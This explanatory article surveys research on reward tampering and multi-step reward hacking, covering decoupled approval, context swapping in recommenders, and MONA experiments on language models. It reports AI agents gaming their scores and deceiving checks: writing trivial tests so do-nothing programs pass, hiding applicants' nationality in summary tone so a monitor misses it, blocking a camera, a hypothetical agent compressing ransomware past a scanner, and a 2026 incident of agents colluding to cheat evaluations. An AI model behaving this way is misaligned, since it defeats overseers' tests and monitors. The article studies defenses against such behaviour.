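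The detector had missed no episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent it had not seen before, but that agent had never trained against it. Once the penalty became part of the reward, training reinforced whatever tampering the detector failed to catch. The same penalty lowered tampering from 6% to 2% in the agent with the secure reward, because that agent gained nothing from tampering that escaped detection.

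Penalizing detected tampering is therefore a poor way to train an agent that still has an incentive to tamper. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) makes the same point about assistants that influence their users. Developers can penalize only the tampering they detect, and it is hard to tell whether a system has changed what its users want.

A detector can be more useful if developers keep it out of training and use it only to decide whether to release an agent. If they also train against it, fewer alarms could mean either that the agent has stopped tampering or that its tampering now goes undetected. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining a penalty with decoupling. The penalty discourages the tampering the detector catches, and decoupling keeps training from reinforcing the rest. They did not test this combination in an agent whose feedback went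 through the blocks.

### A thousand random problems

Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions. They drew the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states at random, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. The evaluator was again an agent that had learned each problem without corruption. The researchers counted a trained agent as successful if its true return was more than 80% of the evaluator's.

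DA-PG succeeded in all 1,000 problems, while Approval PG succeeded in 35%. Approval PG received more observed approval on average, which is what its training rewarded, but its true approval was lower.

These problems test decoupling more severely than Unlock Door in one respect, because every action can affect the chance of reaching a corrupt state. A myopic agent therefore has opportunities to tamper at almost every step, which may be why myopic training alone did so much worse here. The proof shows only that corruption cancels out on average, but the remaining noise did not prevent learning in any of the 1,000 problems.

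The problems were favorable to the method in another respect, however, because each state had a fixed offset, which makes the theorem's assumption hold exactly. With only 10 states, an agent could also visit each one often enough to average out the noise. The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm works when the theorem's assumption holds, but does not show what happens when it fails.

### Seek-Avoid: an evaluator that already discourages tampering

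In a second REALab task, *Seek-Avoid*, the agent collects objects that add points and avoids objects that subtract them. Decoupling made no visible difference to tampering in this task.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68% | 1.6 |
| Approval QL | 1% | 10.0 |
| DA-QL | 3% | 13.4 |
| Approval PG | 1% | 14.4 |
| DA-PG | 1% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 1% | 14.1 |

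DA-QL had a higher return than Approval QL, but Approval QL's returns on this task varied more between runs than any other agent's, so the gap is weak evidence.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the low tampering rates to a different evaluator. For this task, they trained the approval network with a penalty for tampering, so it disapproved of actions that moved the blocks. That disapproval may have outweighed the immediate gain from a corrupted reading. It may also have kept the agents away from the blocks, so that they seldom learned that tampering was rewarded. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, Approval QL and Approval PG tampered so little that decoupling could hardly reduce it further.

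The experimenters calculated the penalty by comparing the true reward with the observed reward at every step, which they could do because they ran the simulation. A company that trains an assistant on user ratings has no record of what each user would have said without the assistant's influence.

In Seek-Avoid, the agents' behavior also depended heavily on the evaluator's judgment. When the approval network was trained without that penalty, it often tampered, and so did the agents that learned from it. Decoupling passes on the evaluator's preferences without the corruption, so if the evaluator's preferred route disturbs the blocks, an agent that learns those preferences correctly will disturb them too.

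### What the blocks could not do

According to Kumar and colleagues, REALab is a valid but incomplete "unit test", a programming term for a quick check of one property. If a method fails in REALab, developers should be very wary of using it in the real world. Success means less, because blocks can be tampered with in far fewer ways than people can.

The two-block registers can shift every later reading by a constant or change a single reading, but they can't permanently raise the feedback for only particular actions, as a recommendation does when it makes the user a lasting fan of the game. DA-PG's 6% in Unlock Door is therefore not evidence of how well the method works against lasting self-aggrandizing effects.

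The simulation may still have broken the theorem's assumption in milder ways, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. One possibility is that the amount of corruption depended on the query, because the program places the offset block according to the query's score, and a push that hits the block in one place may miss it in another. DA-PG did well anyway, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody measured how often corruption varied in this way or how large the effect was.

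The evaluator was also much harder to influence than a person would be. The approval network received the agent's view of the room directly, not through a register, so the agent could not tamper with the record of what it had seen. The agent also could not change the network's evaluations, only the blocks that stored them. Kumar and colleagues argue that this difference is unimportant if the agent observes the same feedback either way. They are right about that case, but a persuaded person is unlikely to raise every evaluation by the same amount, as a displaced block does.

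Human approval would also be scarcer and less accurate. One person giving a score every second, day and night, would need more than three years to give 100 million scores. Many of the agents stopped improving well before that many scores, and Uesato and colleagues were studying what agents eventually learn, not how quickly. Still, their experiments don't show whether decoupled approval works with the few thousand noisier scores that a person might realistically give.

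### Since 2020

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a test of decoupled approval with human evaluators or larger agents. Kumar and colleagues built REALab on one of DeepMind's internal simulators, so outside researchers would have to build their own version to repeat the Unlock Door experiment. That obstacle doesn't apply to the 1,000 random problems or the two-action example, which need only a short program and an ordinary computer.

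Later work on decoupled approval has been theoretical. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats it as one case of a more general approach, in which designers identify "delicate" parts of the world and remove the agent's incentive to control them. For decoupled approval, the delicate part is whatever produces the reward.

Researchers have continued to study tampering in small agents. The 2026 paper *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, for example, reports that agents solved a task in all 20 training runs, but in only 4 of 20 when they had an extra action that reset their own reward signal.

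Researchers now test different defenses. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) have the agent check new experience before learning from it. When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent expected, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then uses the agent's *current* estimate of what is valuable to predict how well each copy would do, and discards the new experience if the copy trained on it would do worse.

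Opryshko and colleagues tested this in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with 10 training runs each. One of the grid worlds was a version of the rocks and diamonds problem, in which a switch makes rocks appear to be worth 10 points. Ordinary agents exploited the false rewards in all seven tasks, while agents with the check did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. They also compared the method with an agent that stopped learning early, but not with decoupled approval.

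Decoupled approval needs an evaluator who can judge actions that nobody took and who keeps giving feedback while the agent learns. The newer method needs no such evaluator, but it needs some early experience that is free of tampering so that the agent can form a reasonable estimate of what is valuable. For the grid worlds, the experimenters collected this experience in versions of the worlds where the agent had no opportunity to tamper. The method's guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the estimate of the agent's true performance is off by at most ε, both for accepting an experience and for rejecting it, then accepting the experience can leave the agent at most 2ε worse off than rejecting it.

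*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to decoupled approval, combines myopic optimization with approval and tests this on language models as well as in a grid world. However, it leaves out the decoupling. The evaluator scores the action that the agent takes, so the agent can still gain by influencing that score.

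## Rotating learners so that none is scored on the users it has changed

Myopic optimization keeps an agent from getting credit for what its users do later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this protection can fail when developers add a second layer of training, even if they leave the agent's own training alone. They proposed training many learners at once and moving them between groups of users, so that when one learner changes a group, another gets the benefit. This worked in two very small test problems but not in a simulated news recommender.

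### How a recommender changes its own data

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Making users more predictable is a case of *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which a learning system's own behavior changes the data it later receives. The data also shift when a crash predictor trained in summer is used on snowy roads, but the predictor didn't cause that shift.

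A learner can change who its users are or what they want. A news site that publishes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, leaving a more uniform audience. It may also change the readers who stay, since people tend to find a false story more believable if they have seen it before. When the users also evaluate the learner, these changes can amount to tampering with the evaluation.

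Some shifts are welcome. A collision alarm is supposed to make its own predictions false, because drivers who hear it avoid the crash. But the recommender's designers wanted accurate predictions about the users they already had.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behavior would raise the score, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist. The incentive to drive away unpredictable users is present whenever some users are harder to predict than others. Myopic training can hide it, but changing the training method can reveal it again.

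### Selection on top of myopic training

Population-based training, which Hubinger mentioned as a risk for oracles, is one such change. It takes a group of learners through four repeated steps:

1. Each learner trains on its own for T steps, known as the *interval*.
2. The program compares the learners' scores.
3. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.
4. It makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

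Step 1 is the *inner loop*, and the other three steps are the *outer loop*. Suppose every learner is myopic, but one happens to change its users in a way that raises its later scores. Its own training does not reward it for this. But its score at the end of the interval is higher, so the program copies it, including whatever made it change its users.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

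To find out which methods reveal the incentive, Krueger and colleagues built a "unit test" based on the prisoner's dilemma. The learner plays each round against its own previous action and gets these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner 1/2 more now than cooperating, whatever it did before. But cooperating adds 1 to the next reward, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperating stands for changing the users, because it lowers the current reward and raises later ones. A myopic learner should therefore defect, so a training method passes if its learners mostly defect and fails if they mostly cooperate.

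In a second test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The best prediction for both is 0, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error now but makes the next step easier. A method fails to the extent that its learners accept the extra error to get the easier step.

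| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Myopic policy gradient, or ordinary gradient descent on the prediction test | Passed |
| The same, with population-based training on top | Often failed with large populations and short intervals |
| The same, with an outer loop that maximizes total reward over the interval | Could fail the prisoner's dilemma test, but only with intervals longer than one step |
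| Myopic Q-learning with no outer loop | Failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs |

Large populations are more likely to contain a learner that does unusually well by cooperating, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Population-based training could fail even with an interval of one step if it compares only single rewards. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. If learner 1 starts defecting, it earns 1/2, and the program copies it over learner 2. At the next step, learner 2 earns 1/2 because it cooperated on the previous step, but learner 1 earns −1/2. By the same payoffs, both defectors earn −1/2 at the third step, while the cooperators still earn 0. After the fifth step, the program has replaced both defectors with cooperators. Each learner's current reward depends on its own recent behavior, so ranking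 current rewards also favors learners that cooperated in the past.

Q-learning failed for a related reason. It stores an average reward for each action. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But a learner usually repeats its previous action, so the two averages come mostly from steps with different previous actions. In the runs that failed, both stored values stayed near −0.07. The same kind of confounding made decoupled Q-learning favor tampering when it lacked the importance-sampling correction.

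The Q-learning failures depended on how the experimenters started the learners. Each began as if it had just cooperated, with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without a start of this kind, the learners always learned to defect. With it, the failures continued even in runs of 50,000 steps.

### Moving the learners

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, works as follows:

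1. The developers set up N copies of the environment, or N similar ones, with one learner in each.
2. Each learner takes one action and gets its reward.
3. Every learner moves to the next environment, and the last moves to the first.
4. After T steps, the outer loop compares the learners and copies the best.

If N is larger than T, no learner visits the same environment twice before the comparison.

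Suppose recommenders A and B each serve a group of 100 users (the numbers are invented). Showing a group what it already likes gets 60 clicks a day. Pushing it toward sensational stories gets only 50 that day, but from the next day on, the group gives 30 extra clicks a day to whichever recommender serves it. Further pushes don't increase those 30 extra clicks. A pushes every day, and B never does.

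| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, staying with group 1 | 50 | 80 |
| B, staying with group 2 | 60 | 60 |
| A, moving from group 1 to group 2 | 50 | 50 |
| B, moving from group 2 to group 1 | 60 | 90 |

If the recommenders keep the same groups of users, the outer loop copies A after the second day. If they swap groups, B gets the extra clicks from the group that A influenced, so the outer loop copies B instead.

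The five learners in the prisoner's dilemma behave similarly. The next table counts the defectors after each round of selection, starting when learner 1 begins to defect. (The counts follow from the payoffs, with one learner replaced per round. Krueger and colleagues work through only the first two rounds without swapping.)

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners stay | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
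| Learners swap | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

With swapping, a defector moves on before its defection lowers the next reward. A cooperator that takes its place earns −1, the lowest reward in the group, so the program replaces it with a copy of a defector. Defection, the myopic behavior that the test requires, therefore spreads to all five learners.

In the experiments, swapping reduced cooperation to near the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented every Q-learning failure.

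### The news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step has five parts:

1. The program draws a user, and the types with higher loyalty appear more often.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses an article type for the top position.
3. The user clicks on an article, at random but according to their interests, and the recommender learns from the click.
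4. The loyalty of that user type changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. Its interest in the topic of the top article rises slightly, and its other interests shrink in comparison.

The experimenters trained 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every 10 steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. They measured how far each user type's interests had moved from their starting point and how much the mix of users had changed.

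Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated.

Greater accuracy could cause some of this drift by itself, because an accurate recommender shows people more of their favorite topic. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy, and with more drift above that. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

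Context swapping had no significant effect on this drift. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. The 20 audiences started out identical but grew apart, so a recommender that had adapted to one audience could be moved to another with different tastes. Krueger and colleagues say they tried swapping "for completeness". They don't consider it appropriate for this environment and see a need for other remedies.

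They also call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. It does show that the choice of training method can make users change more, even when the score and the inner training stay the same, but it can't measure how much real recommenders change people, because its users are programmed to change.

### When the benefit finds its way back

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* points out that swapping weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because learners eventually return to environments they have already changed. In the example with two recommenders, A returns to group 1 on day 3. If A pushes only on day 1, it loses 10 clicks that day and gains 30 on day 3.

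A gains from the push if the outer loop rewards each recommender for its own three-day total. It gains less if the outer loop ranks the recommenders against each other, because B also collects the extra clicks on day 2. More environments and shorter intervals delay the return, but each additional environment needs its own learner and users.

Context swapping assumes that the environments don't influence one another. Users who talk to each other can break this assumption by spreading the effect of A's push from group 1 to group 2. If more than a third of the effect reaches group 2 by day 2, A recovers its 10 clicks there without going back to group 1. Rival oracles have a similar problem when their forecasts affect the same market.

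The scheme fails more completely if A and B are copies of a single network with shared weights, because it then makes no difference which copy gets the extra clicks. Over two days, two copies that push get 130 clicks each, with or without swapping, compared with 120 each for two copies that don't push. A company that compared whole versions of its recommender would choose the one that pushes. Myopic Q-learning could also fail again, because each group's previous learner would have followed the same policy as its current one.

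Separate learners can also all push users the same way. As long as pushing loses clicks, a learner that stops still does better under swapping, because it gets the extra clicks from groups that others have pushed without losing any itself. But if the story that gets the most clicks today is also the one that changes the users, a learner gains nothing by stopping. The news simulation comes close to this, because every recommendation raises interest in its own topic.

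*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* reran that simulation 100 times, with ten recommendations at each step. Swapping slowed the drift in interests at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually produced more drift because training on varied audiences made the recommenders more accurate. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, so removing the incentive can't be enough to protect users like these.

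The same paper tested an alternative that keeps each recommender with the same users. As in the proposal to reward predicted clicks, the outer loop scores each recommender as if its users still had their original interests. This reduced the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. The calculation was easy because the program had an exact record of every user's interests, which a real platform would have to estimate.

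### Use outside simulations

The rerun appears to be the only later test of context swapping, and as of October 2026 there is no sign that any platform or language model developer has adopted the method. Other researchers have discussed the problem more than this remedy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) connect auto-induced shift to the worry that recommenders trained for long-term reward will manipulate their users, and *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists it among the sources of changing data. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that before deploying a recommender, designers should estimate how it would shift its users' preferences.

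What a system shows people can change how they respond later. *Focus on the Long-Term*, a study of ads on Google search, found that users became more or less inclined to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had viewed or clicked before. The researchers used this finding to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. In this case, the long-term measure favored better ads. But developers who use such a measure to choose between systems act as an outer loop, and they can reward changes in users that myopic training would ignore.

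*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) extends population methods to language models. If developers selected among models using ratings from the users each had served, they could favor a model that had made its users rate more generously. Context swapping would naturally mean giving each model new users before every comparison. That would protect the comparison only while the models had separate users, and a chatbot that serves everyone with one set of weights has no other learner to swap with.

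## Language models: approval one step at a time, and the influence that remains

Unlike context swapping, MONA (*Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*) works with a single model. It rewards each step according to an evaluator's forecast of how useful that step will be, and gives the step no credit for what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it mainly on language models that work through a task in two steps.

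MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets an undeserved high score through two or more steps that only work together. For example, an agent might write an easy exam in its first step and pass it in its second.

### Credit for a single step

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the discounted rewards that follow. MONA credits the action at step i with only two terms:

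R_i = I_i + A_i

I_i is the immediate reward for the step, and A_i is the evaluator's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The rest of the policy gradient update stays the same. In practice, the developers run a complete episode, split it into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and pass these to a standard training algorithm.

The approval must not depend on the action's outcome. If the evaluator scored the action after seeing its outcome, later rewards would again affect the update through A_i.

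Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to compare the agent's incentives under ordinary training and MONA. In ordinary training, an action can earn credit by controlling any later state or reward, whereas in MONA it can earn credit only through the state it immediately produces and the two rewards for that step, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a hack for later.

Short-sighted training can still produce a capable agent if the approval is good. Suppose the evaluator bases its approval of each action on how well an expert would do if they took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues show that a perfectly trained MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert. For example, if the expert would earn 10 after their usual move and 12 after another, the agent learns the better move, while an agent trained to imitate the expert would learn the usual one.

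### Tests that are too easy

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, received a programming problem and wrote ten test cases for it. It then wrote a program, and the training system scored the program by running it against those tests. This is a simple case of delegated oversight, where people rely on the agent for part of the evaluation.

A second copy of Flash, kept fixed during training, rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score was the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test rating counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

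The table shows the credit for two sets of tests under this formula, with invented results and no discounting. Both sets get a rating of 0.9, because the rating depends only on whether the tests are correct.

| Tests | Weighted test rating | Score for the program | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| The same easy test ten times | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

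Ordinary training reinforces the easy tests because it credits them with the program's high score. MONA gives both sets of tests the same credit, so it neither encourages nor discourages easy tests.

The researchers trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems. After about 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had improved the programs, but the agents' tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary agent's tests used only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent's tests also included whole sentences.

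After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. That program was eight characters shorter than one that called Python's sorting function, a saving worth 0.016 points. Later the agent switched to programs that returned a constant.

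After training, the ordinary agents scored high on their own tests but poorly on separate tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on the separate ones. Both kinds of agent had tried the hack during training, so the difference came from what training reinforced.

Google had already tuned Flash heavily on programming, so the researchers had to make it worse before training by prompting it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution. With a normal prompt, the model still learned the hack from ordinary training but learned nothing new from MONA. The experiment is good evidence that MONA avoids this hack, but much weaker evidence that it can improve a model that is already competent.

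### Loan decisions hidden in the tone

The second experiment tested whether an agent would learn to hide information from a monitor. Flash read a loan application and summarized it without the applicant's nationality. In the next step it saw only the summary and decided whether to accept the loan.

The researchers generated the applications so that nationality would help predict the right decision. They first labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, then reversed 30% of the labels at random. They then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. Comparing income with expenses therefore gives the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality gives it every time.

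A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without nationality is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

and the best with it is 1. Another copy of Flash read each summary and imposed a penalty for any reference to nationality, even an indirect one.

In five runs with each method, the MONA agents reached a score of about 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored higher. The monitor gave both kinds of agent negligible penalties at most. To check where the extra score came from, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the correct answer the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

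The ordinary agents had learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, although nothing in the prompt suggested using a code. In one example, an applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application listed her as Welsh, but "very little disposable income" when it listed her as English with the same figures.

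The monitor may have contributed little to this. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that Flash tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. The experiment shows that training can produce hidden signals that a monitor misses, but not that pressure from the monitor caused them.

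The researchers also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Flash and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did almost as well, because a gloomy summary makes any reader more likely to reject the loan. Later the agent did much better than the copy because it had learned to read its own signals, so this hack needs both steps.

### A blocked camera

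The third experiment, *Camera Dropbox*, models tampering with a sensor. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the intended score is just under 1. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both into the hole and earn almost 2.

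The researchers calculated the approval by working out the best policy for a reward that counted the first box as 1 and every further box as −1, then rating each action by how well that policy would do afterward. This evaluator knew the right behavior in advance, so its task was much easier than the one most human evaluators face.

An agent that looked one step ahead learned the intended behavior, but agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task reliably. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizons.

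The size of the difference is clearest with neural networks, which the researchers trained ten times with each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data the researchers released.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Approval could have produced this result just by steering the agent away from the camera before it discovered the hack. To rule that out, Farquhar and colleagues started some agents with a policy that always hacked. With MONA training, these agents stopped hacking in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task.

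They also made the boxes partly transparent, so that the agent needed up to three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before agents found it. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the simplest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

### What short horizons cost

A MONA agent learns only plans whose individual steps look good to the evaluator. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An evaluator who thought it was a blunder would have disapproved, and a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. In Go, missing such a move would only weaken the agent, because the rules define winning exactly. When the score is flawed, a baffling plan with a high score might be brilliant or a hack, and the evaluator often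 can't tell which.

None of the three experiments measures this drawback well. In each one, the reward lost under MONA came from cheating, so a lower score was an improvement. Measuring the drawback would require a task where ordinary training finds legitimate plans that evaluators don't understand.

A fourth environment gave no clear result because ordinary training did not produce a hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in exactly half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents tried signalling their limits, for example by opening with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. MONA agents did the same.

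Developers can trade some safety for performance by letting the agent learn from the next few rewards instead of only the next one, but the trade isn't perfectly predictable. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent earns 91 if it looks one step ahead but −91 if it looks two steps ahead.

They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited damage and developers could probably detect their hacks. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable. As an example of what might come later, they described an agent that is trained to make money through a computer and starts sending ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then train the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would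 not learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the evaluator.

### Where the approval comes from

The protection depends on how the evaluator arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, from the safest to one that gives up most of the benefit.

| How the evaluator scores an action | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help the evaluator finish the task personally | The agent can't learn plans the evaluator couldn't carry out |
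| Predicts how useful it will be, given that the agent will continue | The agent learns steps that only look useful |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack's high reward and recommend it |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The action may nudge the evaluator into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent learns any hack that works in the simulator |

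At the far end, the evaluator lets the agent finish the task in the real world and scores the action by the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

One experiment used outcome-based approval in the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, an untrained copy of Flash made the decision, and the approval the agent received depended on whether that decision was correct. Although the agent had no future self to cooperate with, it still learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants, and the copy rejected those applicants.

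Little follow-up work appears to have been published. Heath replaced the calculated approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two simple statistical models estimated how likely an action was to lead to intended behavior and how likely it was to lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run with calibrated estimates, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

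That run lasted 1,536 steps, about 31 full-length episodes, compared with roughly a million steps in the original experiment. The agent had barely learned to push one box into a hole, so it had little chance to learn a trick that takes two. Heath acknowledges this. Most of the results also come from a single run each. The study makes it easier for others to test learned approval at full length, but it doesn't yet show whether hacking would return.

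### Influence within the step

Under MONA, the agent can still gain by influencing the score for its current step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. This takes only one step, so MONA reinforces it just as ordinary training would. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an action also earns more approval if it makes a human rater overestimate its benefits.

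They argue that hacks within a single step are usually easier to detect, and advise developers to make each step no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately. A step might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. But an agent can still change a program that scores it with a single command, or mislead a reader with a single message.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether language models exploit faulty scores without any training on the task. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text. In some puzzles, the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted.

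In the puzzle that most resembles tampering, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can instead use a bucket that makes them all look watered. The table shows averages over 100 episodes.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

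Three of the models collected reward for tomatoes they hadn't watered. This is weak evidence that they meant to tamper, because the prompts didn't tell them what the task was. None came close to the observed maximum, so they did not fully exploit the bucket.

In other puzzles, training widened the gap between the two scores. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. In a boat-race puzzle, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles but is meant to complete laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step on and off a single tile. Their observed reward rose to about 22, but their hidden score ended near 0, compared with a maximum of roughly 50. Before training, the models had done badly on both measures.

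An algorithm that compares individual actions taken from the same position didn't help in the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. It still credits actions with later rewards, so this was not a test of MONA. Myopic training on the puzzle's own reward would be unlikely to fix the boat race, because stepping on the tile is rewarded immediately. To fix it, MONA would need an evaluator who disapproved of going back and forth. The training experiments left out the tomato puzzle, so they show that optimization leads models to exploit flawed scores, but don't directly show that it increases tampering.

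The most serious recent case was the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents' main aim seems to have been to understand how a scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), as quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

### Carrying out one proposal and scoring another

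Decoupled approval addresses the part of this problem that comes from carrying out an action. Applied to a language-model agent, the procedure of Uesato and colleagues would have five steps:

1. The model reads its task and everything that has happened so far, which together form the state s.
2. It writes two proposals for its next action, a and k, sampled separately from the same prompt. They might be two commands for a computer.
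3. A program carries out a.
4. The evaluator reads k and scores it. Nobody carries it out.
5. Training changes the probability of k according to the score.

A language model writes its proposal one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The log-probability in the update is therefore a sum over the tokens of the proposal that the evaluator scored:

log π(k | s) = log π(k₁ | s) + log π(k₂ | s, k₁) + …

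The procedure needs one more proposal per step than MONA does, but no more scores.

Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug, which deserves a 7, or edit the scorer's settings, which deserves a 2 but adds 6 to the next score. MONA would score the edit after it had taken effect and give it an 8, so training would favor the edit. With decoupling, the edit adds 6 to whichever proposal is being scored. On average, this bonus favors neither action, as the proof for additive corruption showed. The proof would not cover a self-aggrandizing edit, such as one that gave extra points only to proposals for further edits.

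MONA and decoupling fit together fairly well. MONA's approval already requires the evaluator to judge an action without seeing its results, which is the usual objection to decoupling. But decoupling also gives up the immediate reward, such as the number of tests a proposed program passes, which nobody knows until the program is run. Running it in a separate copy of the workspace would provide the number, but the program could then raise its own score by interfering with the scorer in that copy.

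When the evaluator is another program, a simpler alternative to decoupling is to score each proposal before the agent carries it out, so the action can't affect its own score. Uesato and colleagues objected that this order requires a person to respond before every action, but the objection is much weaker when a program can score a proposal in seconds. Decoupling is more useful when scores come from people who answer hours later, by which time the agent's actions may have changed the people or their records.

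Decoupling could also become less noisy with current training methods. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO, a common method that samples several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the group's average. Ordinarily, the agent carries out every attempt, so each one can distort its own score by a different amount. Developers could instead carry out one action and then have the evaluator score several other proposals. If the action had added 6 to every score, proposals worth 7 and 2 would receive 13 and 8. These scores differ from their average of 10.5 by +2.5 and −2.5, the same differences as without tampering. The distortion would cancel at every step, instead of only on average over many steps, but the evaluator would have to give several scores per step.

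As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of decoupled approval on language models. Related work uses the word "decoupled" in other senses. *DeepInnovator* (2026), for example, uses one model to advise a research agent and a separate model to reward it, so that the agent can't earn reward by imitating the advice. But the reward is still given for the output the agent produced.

### When the proposal persuades its reader

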